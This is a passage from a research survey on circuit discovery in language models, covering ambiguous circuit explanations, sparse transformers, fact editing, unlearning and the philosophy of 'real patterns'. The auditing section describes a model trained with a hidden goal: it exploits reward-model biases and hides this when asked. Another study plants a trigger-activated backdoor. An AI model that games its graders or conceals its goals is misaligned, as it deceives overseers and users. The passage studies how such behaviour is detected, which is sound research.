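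*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used the opposite procedure. The study found circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, then deleted each circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. In all four models, the best replacement circuits had a faithfulness close to zero. This is evidence that the models had no separate, compact spare circuit that the method could find. It does not rule out alternatives that share connections with the first circuit, because the deletion would break those too.

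### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers when run alone. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

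They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. Several algorithms compute XOR, including

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

A match counted as perfect if swapping the neurons' values between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least some for each algorithm. The usual criteria were therefore not enough to determine which algorithm the network used or where its steps took place.

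An algorithm's shape can sometimes be clear even when the algorithm itself is uncertain. In both formulas above, two separate steps feed a final one, so an analyst could correctly draw two joint routes without knowing what each computes.

When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one labelling. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. Large language models learn many tasks, which might limit the ambiguity, but they also have far more parts.

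The test for circuits was also fairly lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right output, even if it omitted parts of the full network that contributed to that output. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore be fragments of one larger mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They accept that results from toy networks may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

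### Networks with a known circuit

Another way to test a search method is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC perfectly recovered two compiled circuits, with 10 and 15 connections. Mondorf and colleagues also checked their method on small networks made with Tracr.

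Even for these networks, the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation used to define it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three search methods on compiled models. All three recovered the known circuit perfectly, but only when the search used the same kind of ablation as the definition. Suppose a connection carries the same value on every input. Setting that value to zero may break the program, in which case the connection counts as part of the circuit. Replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so under that ablation the connection is left out.

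Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and their features do not share neurons. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a more realistic set of 86 small transformers. They trained each network to respond to swapped activations as a known program would, and penalised any effect on the output from components outside the program's circuit. On the 16 networks used for the main comparison, ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no statistically reliable difference between them, while the original EAP did poorly.

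This benchmark is a better test for chains than for redundant routes. Training removes the influence of everything outside the circuit, so a network has no backups there for a search to miss. The benchmark's version of the name circuit is a chain from a duplicate-token head to an S-inhibition head to a name mover. A method could do well on the benchmark and still miss the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

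The closest evidence on redundant routes is still Chen and colleagues' finding that standard searches do not recover complete OR gates. Testing more combinations of interventions could reveal the missing routes, but there are quickly too many combinations to test in practice.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in a known set of units in a small add-on to a language model. Deleting those units removed the backdoor on every test prompt, but keeping only those units reproduced it in just two of 11 models.

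Some planted units suppressed the backdoor once the rest of the add-on was removed. The backdoor worked almost every time with the first 10 to 30 planted units, but adding more weakened it. All 11 models had a working circuit made entirely of planted units. There were also working circuits that mixed planted units with others, so knowing where the researchers had put the behaviour was not enough to identify a single circuit.

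### Networks trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict Python code. To make the networks easier to understand, they set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers then found the smallest set of nodes that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

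All three circuits they worked through by hand contained short chains. One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and nine connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The first MLP block produces two signals, one that marks the position of a quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. The two signals are joint routes because the head needs both.

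Another circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. A later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type. These two steps resemble the induction chain.

The third circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that in a very long list the average should fall, causing the model to close a nested list as if it were flat. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the best evidence that any of these mechanisms also occurs in ordinary networks, although a different mechanism could fail in the same way.

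The evidence on parallel routes is weaker. While drawing the bracket circuit, the researchers merged a few apparently redundant nodes by hand, so their diagram shows fewer parallel routes than the network contains. They think the redundancy was harmless but warn that merging nodes can hide superposition. Sparse training also discourages a model from spreading one concept over several nodes, so these models may have less redundancy than ordinary ones.

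To compare the models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a smaller effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they do not show that the same connections process it.

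Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which makes it impractical to build the most capable models this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights in such models could be explained individually. This was not true of ordinary models, including Pythia 70M, so the sparse diagrams are probably clear largely because of how the networks were trained.

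## Acting on the diagram: editing, unlearning and auditing

Editing a model means changing one of its answers, for example after a country elects a new leader. Unlearning means removing knowledge or an ability, such as private data the model has memorised, without training a new model from scratch. An audit looks inside a model for behaviour that ordinary tests might not reveal. Each structural category makes predictions about this work:

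| Structure | To stop the behaviour | To detect it from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Disable any one step | Watch any one step |
| Redundant routes | Disable every route, or a part they all depend on | Watch every route, or the point where they meet |
| Additive routes | Disable enough of them to change the answer | Watch several, since each carries only a share |
| Joint routes | Disable any one | Watch all of them, since one alone does not produce the behaviour |
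| Hierarchical circuit | Disable any necessary sub-circuit, which also affects other behaviours that use it | Watch a sub-circuit, which may also be active for other behaviours |

Replacing an answer should be easier than removing it. Suppose a model's routes together give "German" a score of 6 and "French" a score of 0. An edit that adds 10 to "French" changes the answer but leaves every route to "German" intact. If later training weakens the edit's contribution to 4, the model will answer "German" again.

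### Editing a fact without finding it

Early editing methods were based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. One of them, ROME, rewrites part of a single MLP layer. Its designers used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to choose the layer. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time.

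In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J stated correctly. They edited each fact at several layers and measured how much the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this measure, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised that to only 94.8%.

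ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. With other editing methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, even when the task was to erase a fact without replacing it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply.

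Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a related explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for the layers that must process the name "Angela Merkel" before a model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". In the other layers, they substituted values from the same sentence about Bill Gates. Across 2,000 facts, the main path in Llama 3.1 8B had about six stages on average, including the initial vector for the name, and ended around layer 5. For 80% of the facts, they also found an alternative path, which was usually longer and ended around layer 14. In Qwen3 8B, they found an alternative path for 83% of the facts.

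If recall takes several steps, an edit can work at any step that recall depends on, wherever the fact is stored. The evidence for redundancy is less clear. Hochman and colleagues counted a path as an alternative if its layers differed at all from those of the main path, so the two could share some layers. They also do not know whether models use the deeper paths in ordinary runs.

Some edits do leave the old fact in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues studied two editing methods in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026): ROME, and MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several layers. When they disabled a small part of the edited weights, the original answer usually came back. They conclude that these edits suppress the old fact by making later layers attend too strongly to the new signal. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor found where the model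 stores the fact.

### Edits and multi-step questions

If a model answers a two-step question with a chain, changing one fact should also change the answers that depend on it. Whether this happens depends on which layers look up the fact. *CaKE* (2025) points out that an edit confined to early layers can miss a second step that happens in later layers, while an edit confined to late layers takes effect after the first step is done. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their small transformers, whose upper layers could not look up facts that the models had learned only as single facts.

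Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, used a circuit diagram to decide which parts of a model to edit when updating a fact. They ranked the model's connections by their estimated effect on a multi-step question involving the fact, and kept the top 10,000 in GPT-2 XL. They then trained small additions to the weights of this circuit's components, using only the new fact. The table compares their method with ROME, ordinary fine-tuning across the whole model, and *CaKE*, which trains on extra multi-step examples. The test used 3,000 edits from a version of MQuAKE.

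| Method, GPT-2 XL | Accuracy on the edited fact | Accuracy on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning across the model | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| Circuit-guided editing | 73.9% | 49.0% |

The circuit-guided edits had little effect on two general-knowledge tests, changing scores by at most 0.24%. On GPT-J, their advantage over *CaKE* was smaller, at 59.3% against 56.3% on multi-step questions. The circuit search also used a multi-step question to find where the model needed the fact, which gave it information that ROME lacked.

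Damage can also impair a model's answers to multi-step questions without showing up in tests of single facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied models that keep facts in a separate memory. Deleting 25% of the memory's parameters left accuracy on single facts at 99.7% but reduced accuracy on new two-step combinations from 80.7% to 52.4%. Lost facts cannot explain a drop this large, because two independent lookups at 99.7% would both succeed about 99.4% of the time. The drop may occur because the second lookup needs a more precise intermediate value than naming a single fact does. Checks for an edit's side effects should therefore test whether the model can still combine the facts it was meant to keep.

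### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is a stricter test of the prediction about redundant routes, because the knowledge should remain inaccessible even when someone asks for it in another way. Researchers often check this with a relearning test, in which they train the model a little further and see whether the removed knowledge returns. If it returns faster than the model would learn it from scratch, the model probably still had it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), recovery rates for leading methods have exceeded 88%.

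A single edit may cover several routes if it is made before they branch. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished the MLP layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, they used linear probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components.

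The relearning test retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when causal tracing had chosen the components to edit, but only about 20% when the edit targeted the lookup layers. After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. These results fit a circuit in which one lookup step supplies several ways of expressing the answer. However, the comparison rests on this one task, because relearning in the other tasks was too easy or too hard to show a difference, whichever components were edited.

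Later studies put knowledge into weights chosen in advance, so the researchers knew its location without relying on a search. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on facts about invented authors. They stored the facts to be forgotten only in a random 10% of the vectors that MLP blocks use to write to the residual stream. They then tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or another random 10%.

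With four unlearning methods, knowing the right location gave no statistically reliable improvement in the trade-off between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest. Changing the wrong vectors could reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. This is good evidence that several sets of weights can produce the same change in behaviour, but the experiment did not test relearning.

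*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did include one. The researchers added personal details of invented people to known weights in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then measured how precisely unlearning methods targeted those weights. A score of 0.5 means a method was no more likely to change the relevant weights than other weights, and 1 means perfect targeting. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a method given the correct weights scored 0.915.

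After further training on other people's details, models treated with two of the existing methods revealed many of the supposedly unlearned email addresses. Models treated with the method that used the known location revealed the fewest, but for phone numbers and driver's licences that method was no more resistant than the best existing one. It also used a different training objective from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the location.

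These two studies are compatible if many weights can suppress a fact but fewer can erase it. The size of the change may also matter. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), small and medium-sized changes removed hazardous knowledge more effectively when made to components chosen by a causal search than to the same number of random components. This advantage often faded with larger changes. Lee and colleagues' random 10% may have been enough to suppress the facts from outside the parts of the model that store them.

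The shape of a circuit also seems to predict how hard a fact is to remove. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, compared each item's circuit with two reference circuits, one for items that had been easy to unlearn in trial runs and one for items that had been hard. If s_E and s_H are the item's similarities to the easy and hard circuits, its difficulty is

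difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

Four unlearning methods had an average effectiveness score of 57.8 out of 100 on a set of facts about invented authors. The average fell to 43.7 when the researchers chose items with high difficulty scores and rose to 61.1 when they chose items with low ones. Removing the difficult items also lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the facts to be kept, as expected if the difficult items' circuits shared more parts with the circuits for other behaviours.

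The items that were difficult to unlearn had longer circuits that reached further into the late layers. Length alone should not make a pure chain harder to disrupt, so the longer circuits may contain alternative routes, or the unlearning methods may be worse at changing late connections.

Even a successful removal may not last. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that an erased fact about the Eiffel Tower partly returned in a small Qwen2 model after the researchers erased two unrelated concepts. The model's error on the fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when the fact was erased, then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 after the two later erasures. The fact was still far from restored, but the paper recommends checking again after every later edit. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that such checks should examine the model's parameters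 as well as its answers.

### What an audit can conclude

Finding a mechanism and showing that it changes the model's behaviour is strong evidence that it exists. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. How much weaker depends on the chance d that the audit would have found the mechanism if it were there. If the auditor starts with a probability p that the mechanism exists and the audit never gives false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

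p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. An audit that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 0.6% if it would catch the mechanism 95% of the time, but only to 7.7% if it would catch it 25% of the time. Five independent attempts at the weaker audit would bring the probability down to about 2.6%, but repetition helps much less if every attempt tends to miss the same things. Removing components one at a time will miss a pair of redundant routes however often the auditor repeats the test, and an attribution graph that holds attention fixed will keep omitting the steps that determine where the model attends.

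Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They write that if their methods found no problem, this would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they consider it quite likely that the methods would miss the relevant computation.

A negative result is more informative if the auditor first estimates d by testing the method on models with known hidden mechanisms. The estimate applies only to mechanisms similar to those tested. After removing a circuit, the auditor can also search the rest of the network for a replacement, as in the study of animacy.

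A partial diagram can still be useful, because an intervention may need only one important part of the mechanism. *PATCH* (2025) edits circuits associated with leaks of personal data and reports a better balance between privacy and usefulness than existing defences. Lindsey and colleagues give a more detailed example, using a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model was trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. It learned to exploit those biases and to avoid mentioning them when asked.

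Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts they wrote as a conversation between a person and an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without the conversation format. They then suppressed it along with several related features.

| Unwanted behaviour | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem just written | About 48% | About 12% |
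| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call the emergency number 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

One set of features contributed to all three behaviours, as we would expect of a shared part in a hierarchical circuit. The researchers did not need the complete circuit to reduce these behaviours. But the same features would have been a poor way to detect any particular behaviour, because the main feature was active in every conversation. The researchers also knew how the model had been trained, so the experiment does not show that an auditor without this knowledge would have found the goal.

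The model also tended to recommend chocolate in recipes, which training had rewarded directly. Suppressing the bias features changed its suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. But in the attribution graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came through other paths, including herb features unrelated to the biases. An auditor who traced only the bias features would have found a way to change this answer but missed most of the mechanism behind it.

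## Real structure or analyst's framing: the arguments

Two research groups could study the same behaviour in the same network and publish different diagrams, one showing a chain and the other two parallel routes. One group may have made a mistake, or both may have described the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Which explanation is right depends partly on whether a circuit diagram describes an object in the network, is the analyst's own summary, or describes a pattern that is real at a stated level of detail.

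### Three answers

On the realist view, circuits exist in the network and researchers discover them. Olah and colleagues write that studying the connections between neurons uncovers meaningful algorithms in the weights. They also propose universality, the claim that similar features and circuits appear in different models, which would be good evidence for realism. Nobody designed the induction circuit, but researchers keep finding it in models of different sizes trained on different data. That would be a strange coincidence if the circuit were only the analyst's framing. However, these researchers used similar methods, which can produce the same artefact every time. To rule this out, they would have to show that their methods find no such circuit in an untrained network.

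The opposing view is that the analyst's choices give the circuit its shape. Changing the nodes from whole components to neurons changes the circuit, and so does changing the ablation baseline or the pruning threshold. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks by compressing each one's causal structure into a chain with one link per layer, so even a network with many parallel routes is described as a chain. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) attributes a similar view about people's beliefs to Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. On this view of circuits, weights and the effects of ablations are real, but there is no further fact about which parts make up "the circuit". The best evidence for it is the tiny XOR network in which Méloux and colleagues found dozens of working circuits and more than one matching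 algorithm, although they do not conclude that circuits are unreal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend a position between these two. They hold that a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted mappings between the system's states and the algorithm's variables. The analyst chooses the class, but whether the algorithm then fits is a fact about the system. Similarly, when an analyst chooses attention heads as nodes and mean ablation as the intervention, the network still determines the ablation's effect. This position explains why diagrams vary and why some are wrong. However, it would count too many diagrams as real unless it included an account of which levels of detail and which interventions are worth using.

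### Near-decomposability and hierarchical circuits

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) offers a way to decide where one part of a system ends and another begins. He defines a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems, each with its own subsystems, down to some elementary level. He admits that the choice of elementary level is somewhat arbitrary. The boundaries above it need not be, because many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within a subsystem and only weakly across subsystems.

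His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. A table can list the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of difference. When the table is sorted by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and all the numbers outside the blocks are small. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change.

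A group of components in a hierarchical circuit can reasonably be treated as a unit if a short summary captures what it passes on. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the position and name signals from the S-inhibition heads were enough to predict the logit difference closely. The later heads seem to depend on little else from the earlier computation, which is a good reason to draw a boundary between them and the S-inhibition heads.

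Simon allowed for parts that interact with almost everything. Most industries in an economy trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he treated consumption as a special case. The MLP blocks that Hanna and colleagues found in every circuit they compared may also need to be treated as a special case before the rest of a network divides into groups.

The number of systems that count as hierarchical depends on ε, so being hierarchical is a matter of degree. The analyst chooses ε but not the strengths of the interactions. Simon left open the harder question of whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the parts that are not. The same kind of selection could plausibly affect circuit research, where people publish the mechanisms they managed to understand.

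Simon gave one reason to think that hierarchy is real and not just apparent. He compared two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. One loses all his progress on a watch at each interruption. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the second watchmaker finishes a watch about 4,000 times faster. Systems that evolve through stable intermediate forms should therefore be common. The argument carries over to neural networks only if training builds working parts and then reuses them. Training adjusts all the weights together, so this isn't guaranteed, though the grammar models that Parley studied did learn in stages.

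### Real patterns and chains

To ask whether beliefs are real, Dennett began with a simpler case, a grid of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot describes any such grid in 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with nine exceptions, a shorter description states the rule and lists the exceptions, at about ten bits each. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

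A chain can be a real pattern in this sense. Suppose a model can answer ten questions about the state of any of 1,000 American cities, such as the state's capital or governor. A list of all the answers has 10,000 entries. A description that first matches each city to its state needs 1,000 entries for that step and 500 for the answers about the 50 states, for a total of 1,500.

That compression does not show that the model uses the chain, because a model that had memorised all 10,000 answers would behave the same way. Dennett prints similar bars by two different processes and argues that it can be rational to ignore the difference. Circuit researchers can't ignore it, because they want to know which process the model uses. The data they compress must therefore include the results of interventions. If replacing the internal value for Texas with the one for California changes all ten answers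 for every city in Texas, the chain summarises thousands of intervention results in one sentence.

Dennett also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more work. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of their patterns is real. He remarks that people have got rich by selling astrology but not by betting on it. He uses this contrast to reply to Rorty that if patterns existed only in the eye of the beholder, people would not win bets so much more often by relying on some patterns than on others.

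The same trade-off applies to circuits of different sizes. The total length of a description is

length = bits to state the diagram + bits to list its errors

Suppose a small diagram wrongly predicts the outcomes of 5% of 1,000 interventions, each of which either stops the behaviour or doesn't, and a larger diagram wrongly predicts 2%. With an efficient code, listing the errors takes about 286 bits for the small diagram and 141 for the larger one. GPT-2 has roughly 32,000 connections, so naming one takes about 15 bits, and the 145 bits saved are enough to name nine extra connections. If the analyst wants to predict 10,000 interventions, the saving is enough to name more than 90. The best level of detail therefore depends on how many interventions the analyst wants to predict, though each diagram's error rate depends on the network.

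### Mechanism membership, degeneracy and parallel circuits

Backup components raise the question of whether a part that normally does very little belongs to a mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises the test as requiring that a component be part of the system and that the two be mutually manipulable, meaning that changing the component changes the system's behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the component. A circuit researcher can test the first direction by ablating a head, and the second by switching to prompts that call for the behaviour and measuring whether the head's activity changes.

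The backup head L10H2 in GPT-2 small barely passes the ablation test in the intact model but passes easily once the name movers are removed. So the question of whether L10H2 belongs to the name circuit has a definite answer only once the analyst specifies which other components are present.

Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini object that the test cannot be carried out as stated, because nobody can change a whole without also changing its parts. The objection has some force for circuits. A new prompt changes both the head's activity and the model's answer, so the prompt experiment shows that the head responds to the task but doesn't show that the answer acts on the head. The experiment is still a useful check alongside ablation.

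Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts can do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives the example of a boat with both sails and oars, as opposed to one with twin engines, which is redundant in the engineer's sense. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, Gerald Edelman demonstrated degeneracy in the immune system and proposed it as a general principle of biology. The genetic code is a standard example, because several codons can specify the same amino acid.

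Parallel routes in a circuit can be redundant in two ways. Routes that work similarly can fail together, as a boat's twin engines do when the fuel runs out, while routes that work differently can fail separately, as sails do in calm weather when oars would still work. The three name movers in GPT-2 small are closer to the first kind because they copy the name in similar ways. The name circuit's two routes for the position signal would be closer to the second kind if either could carry the signal alone, and an analyst could look for sentences that disable one route but not the other.

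Degeneracy also occurs between systems. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder in which two simulated networks produced the same rhythm with completely different ion-channel and synapse properties. Recordings from living animals confirmed that different structures can produce the same rhythm. Each simulated network still has a mechanism. Likewise, if two language models solve a task with different circuits, that is evidence against universality, but not against either circuit being real.

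### The argument from unrestricted mappings

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which relabelling the variables changes the shape of a circuit. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One network computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares the results, so B₁ and B₂ jointly determine the answer. Another network also computes whether the first pair matches (D₁), but D₁ has no effect on the output, because the network computes the whole answer in a single step from all four objects (D₂) and copies D₂ to the output.

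Write 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", and define

B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

With these definitions, the second network becomes the first. Setting B₁ to 0 is a single change in the first network, but to do the equivalent in the second, the analyst has to fix D₁ and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it ignores the first pair. If the analyst may only set variables to values, the networks are easy to tell apart, because setting D₁ alone does not affect the second network's answer.

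In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) based a general argument on this kind of freedom. They examined causal abstraction, the theory that an algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. To test an algorithm with a variable v, a researcher applies a reversible map φ to a layer's vector h and reserves some of the numbers in φ(h) for v. They replace those numbers with the corresponding ones from a second input, reverse the map with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does when v takes its value from the second input.

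If φ is a rotation, v can be a direction spread over many neurons. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no further restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different vectors at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
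- At every layer, each possible output has some vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because every input produces its own vector, so φ can identify which input produced it. After a swap, the numbers come from two different inputs, a combination that no single input would produce. Because φ⁻¹ can send this combination to any unused vector, the map can carry out the algorithm itself by sending it to one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

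Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in experiments. They trained flexible non-linear maps to match Pythia models to an algorithm for the name task that checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps produced a perfect match even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and those models don't, so the map must have supplied the ability. The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, and on a different task the maps failed to match one algorithm, probably because they were not powerful enough.

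Before modern neural networks, Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar arguments that loose rules for matching physical states to computational ones make it trivial to say a system implements a computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments because it covers matches that meet a causal requirement.

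### Constraining the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that the contorted maps are implementations in a minimal sense, since each would in principle let someone control the network. But they argue that most of these maps explain very little. Researchers see a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after more training. A map that works like a lookup table doesn't help them predict anything outside the table. In Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with new names.

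Researchers usually allow only linear maps, reasoning that later components can easily read information in that form. During Pythia 410M's training, the scores of linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely than those of non-linear maps did, though linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features. In other cases, they say, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do so.

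*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into something that looks like the variable a researcher is seeking. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Linear maps can also be too strict. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in onion-like layers of different magnitude that no linear map can separate.

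This argument applies less to circuits made of attention heads, because the architecture fixes the nodes before the search begins. It matters more for learned nodes, such as transcoder features, and for claims that a group of components represents a variable such as "Texas". In these cases, matching outputs is not enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this need not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter standard assigns each variable a separate block of the network, which is the kind of assignment a circuit diagram implies.

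### When several diagrams fit

Several different diagrams can fit a network and still describe real structure in it. For example, if components A and B form an OR gate, a search for the smallest faithful circuit may return either one, even though both are part of the gate.

| Components removed | Prediction of "A only" | Prediction of "B only" | Prediction of "A or B" | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
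| None | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| A | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| B | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Each small diagram gets one row wrong, while the description that includes both routes gets every row right. Here the disagreement between searches is a consequence of the network's structure. If extra components never do harm, a complete list of the smallest working circuits tells the analyst exactly which removals the behaviour will survive: those that leave at least one circuit on the list intact. For a two-step route through A₁ and A₂ alongside a separate route through B, the list is {A₁, A₂} and {B}, which amounts to

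(A₁ AND A₂) OR B

A list of components does not show whether A₁ feeds A₂ or both feed something else. It also fails when some components harm performance on the task, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

Several circuit diagrams can describe the same mechanism even if no component appears in all of them. Suppose any two of the components A, B and C are enough to produce a behavior. The smallest circuits are then {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. An analyst who kept only the components common to all three circuits would have nothing left, even though "any two of three" describes the mechanism briefly and accurately.

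In other cases, the diagrams differ because the search is noisy, as with the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found. Combining those diagrams with OR would be wrong. It would also be wrong for the two GPT-2 circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, because deleting one of them was enough to break the behaviour.

The XOR network is harder to explain away, since two different algorithms passed every swap test the researchers tried. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two notations for the same facts. Dennett disagrees, because he thinks two accounts can make different predictions and be right about equally often, with no deeper fact to show which is correct. Circuit researchers can go further than someone interpreting a person, because they can try to find a finer intervention where the algorithms predict different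 results. If they find one, at least one algorithm is wrong at that level of detail, but if there is none, Davidson's comparison seems apt. Multiple diagrams are therefore a problem for the idea that each behaviour has exactly one circuit, but they give little support to the view that circuits are fictions.

### Testing a structural claim

A claim about structure should hold when the method changes. The analyst can repeat the search with other prompts, another kind of ablation and finer nodes, and check whether the same structure appears even if the individual connections differ. For instance, the "Texas" step appeared with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku and with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Stability alone doesn't show that a structure is real, because generic components also turn up repeatedly.

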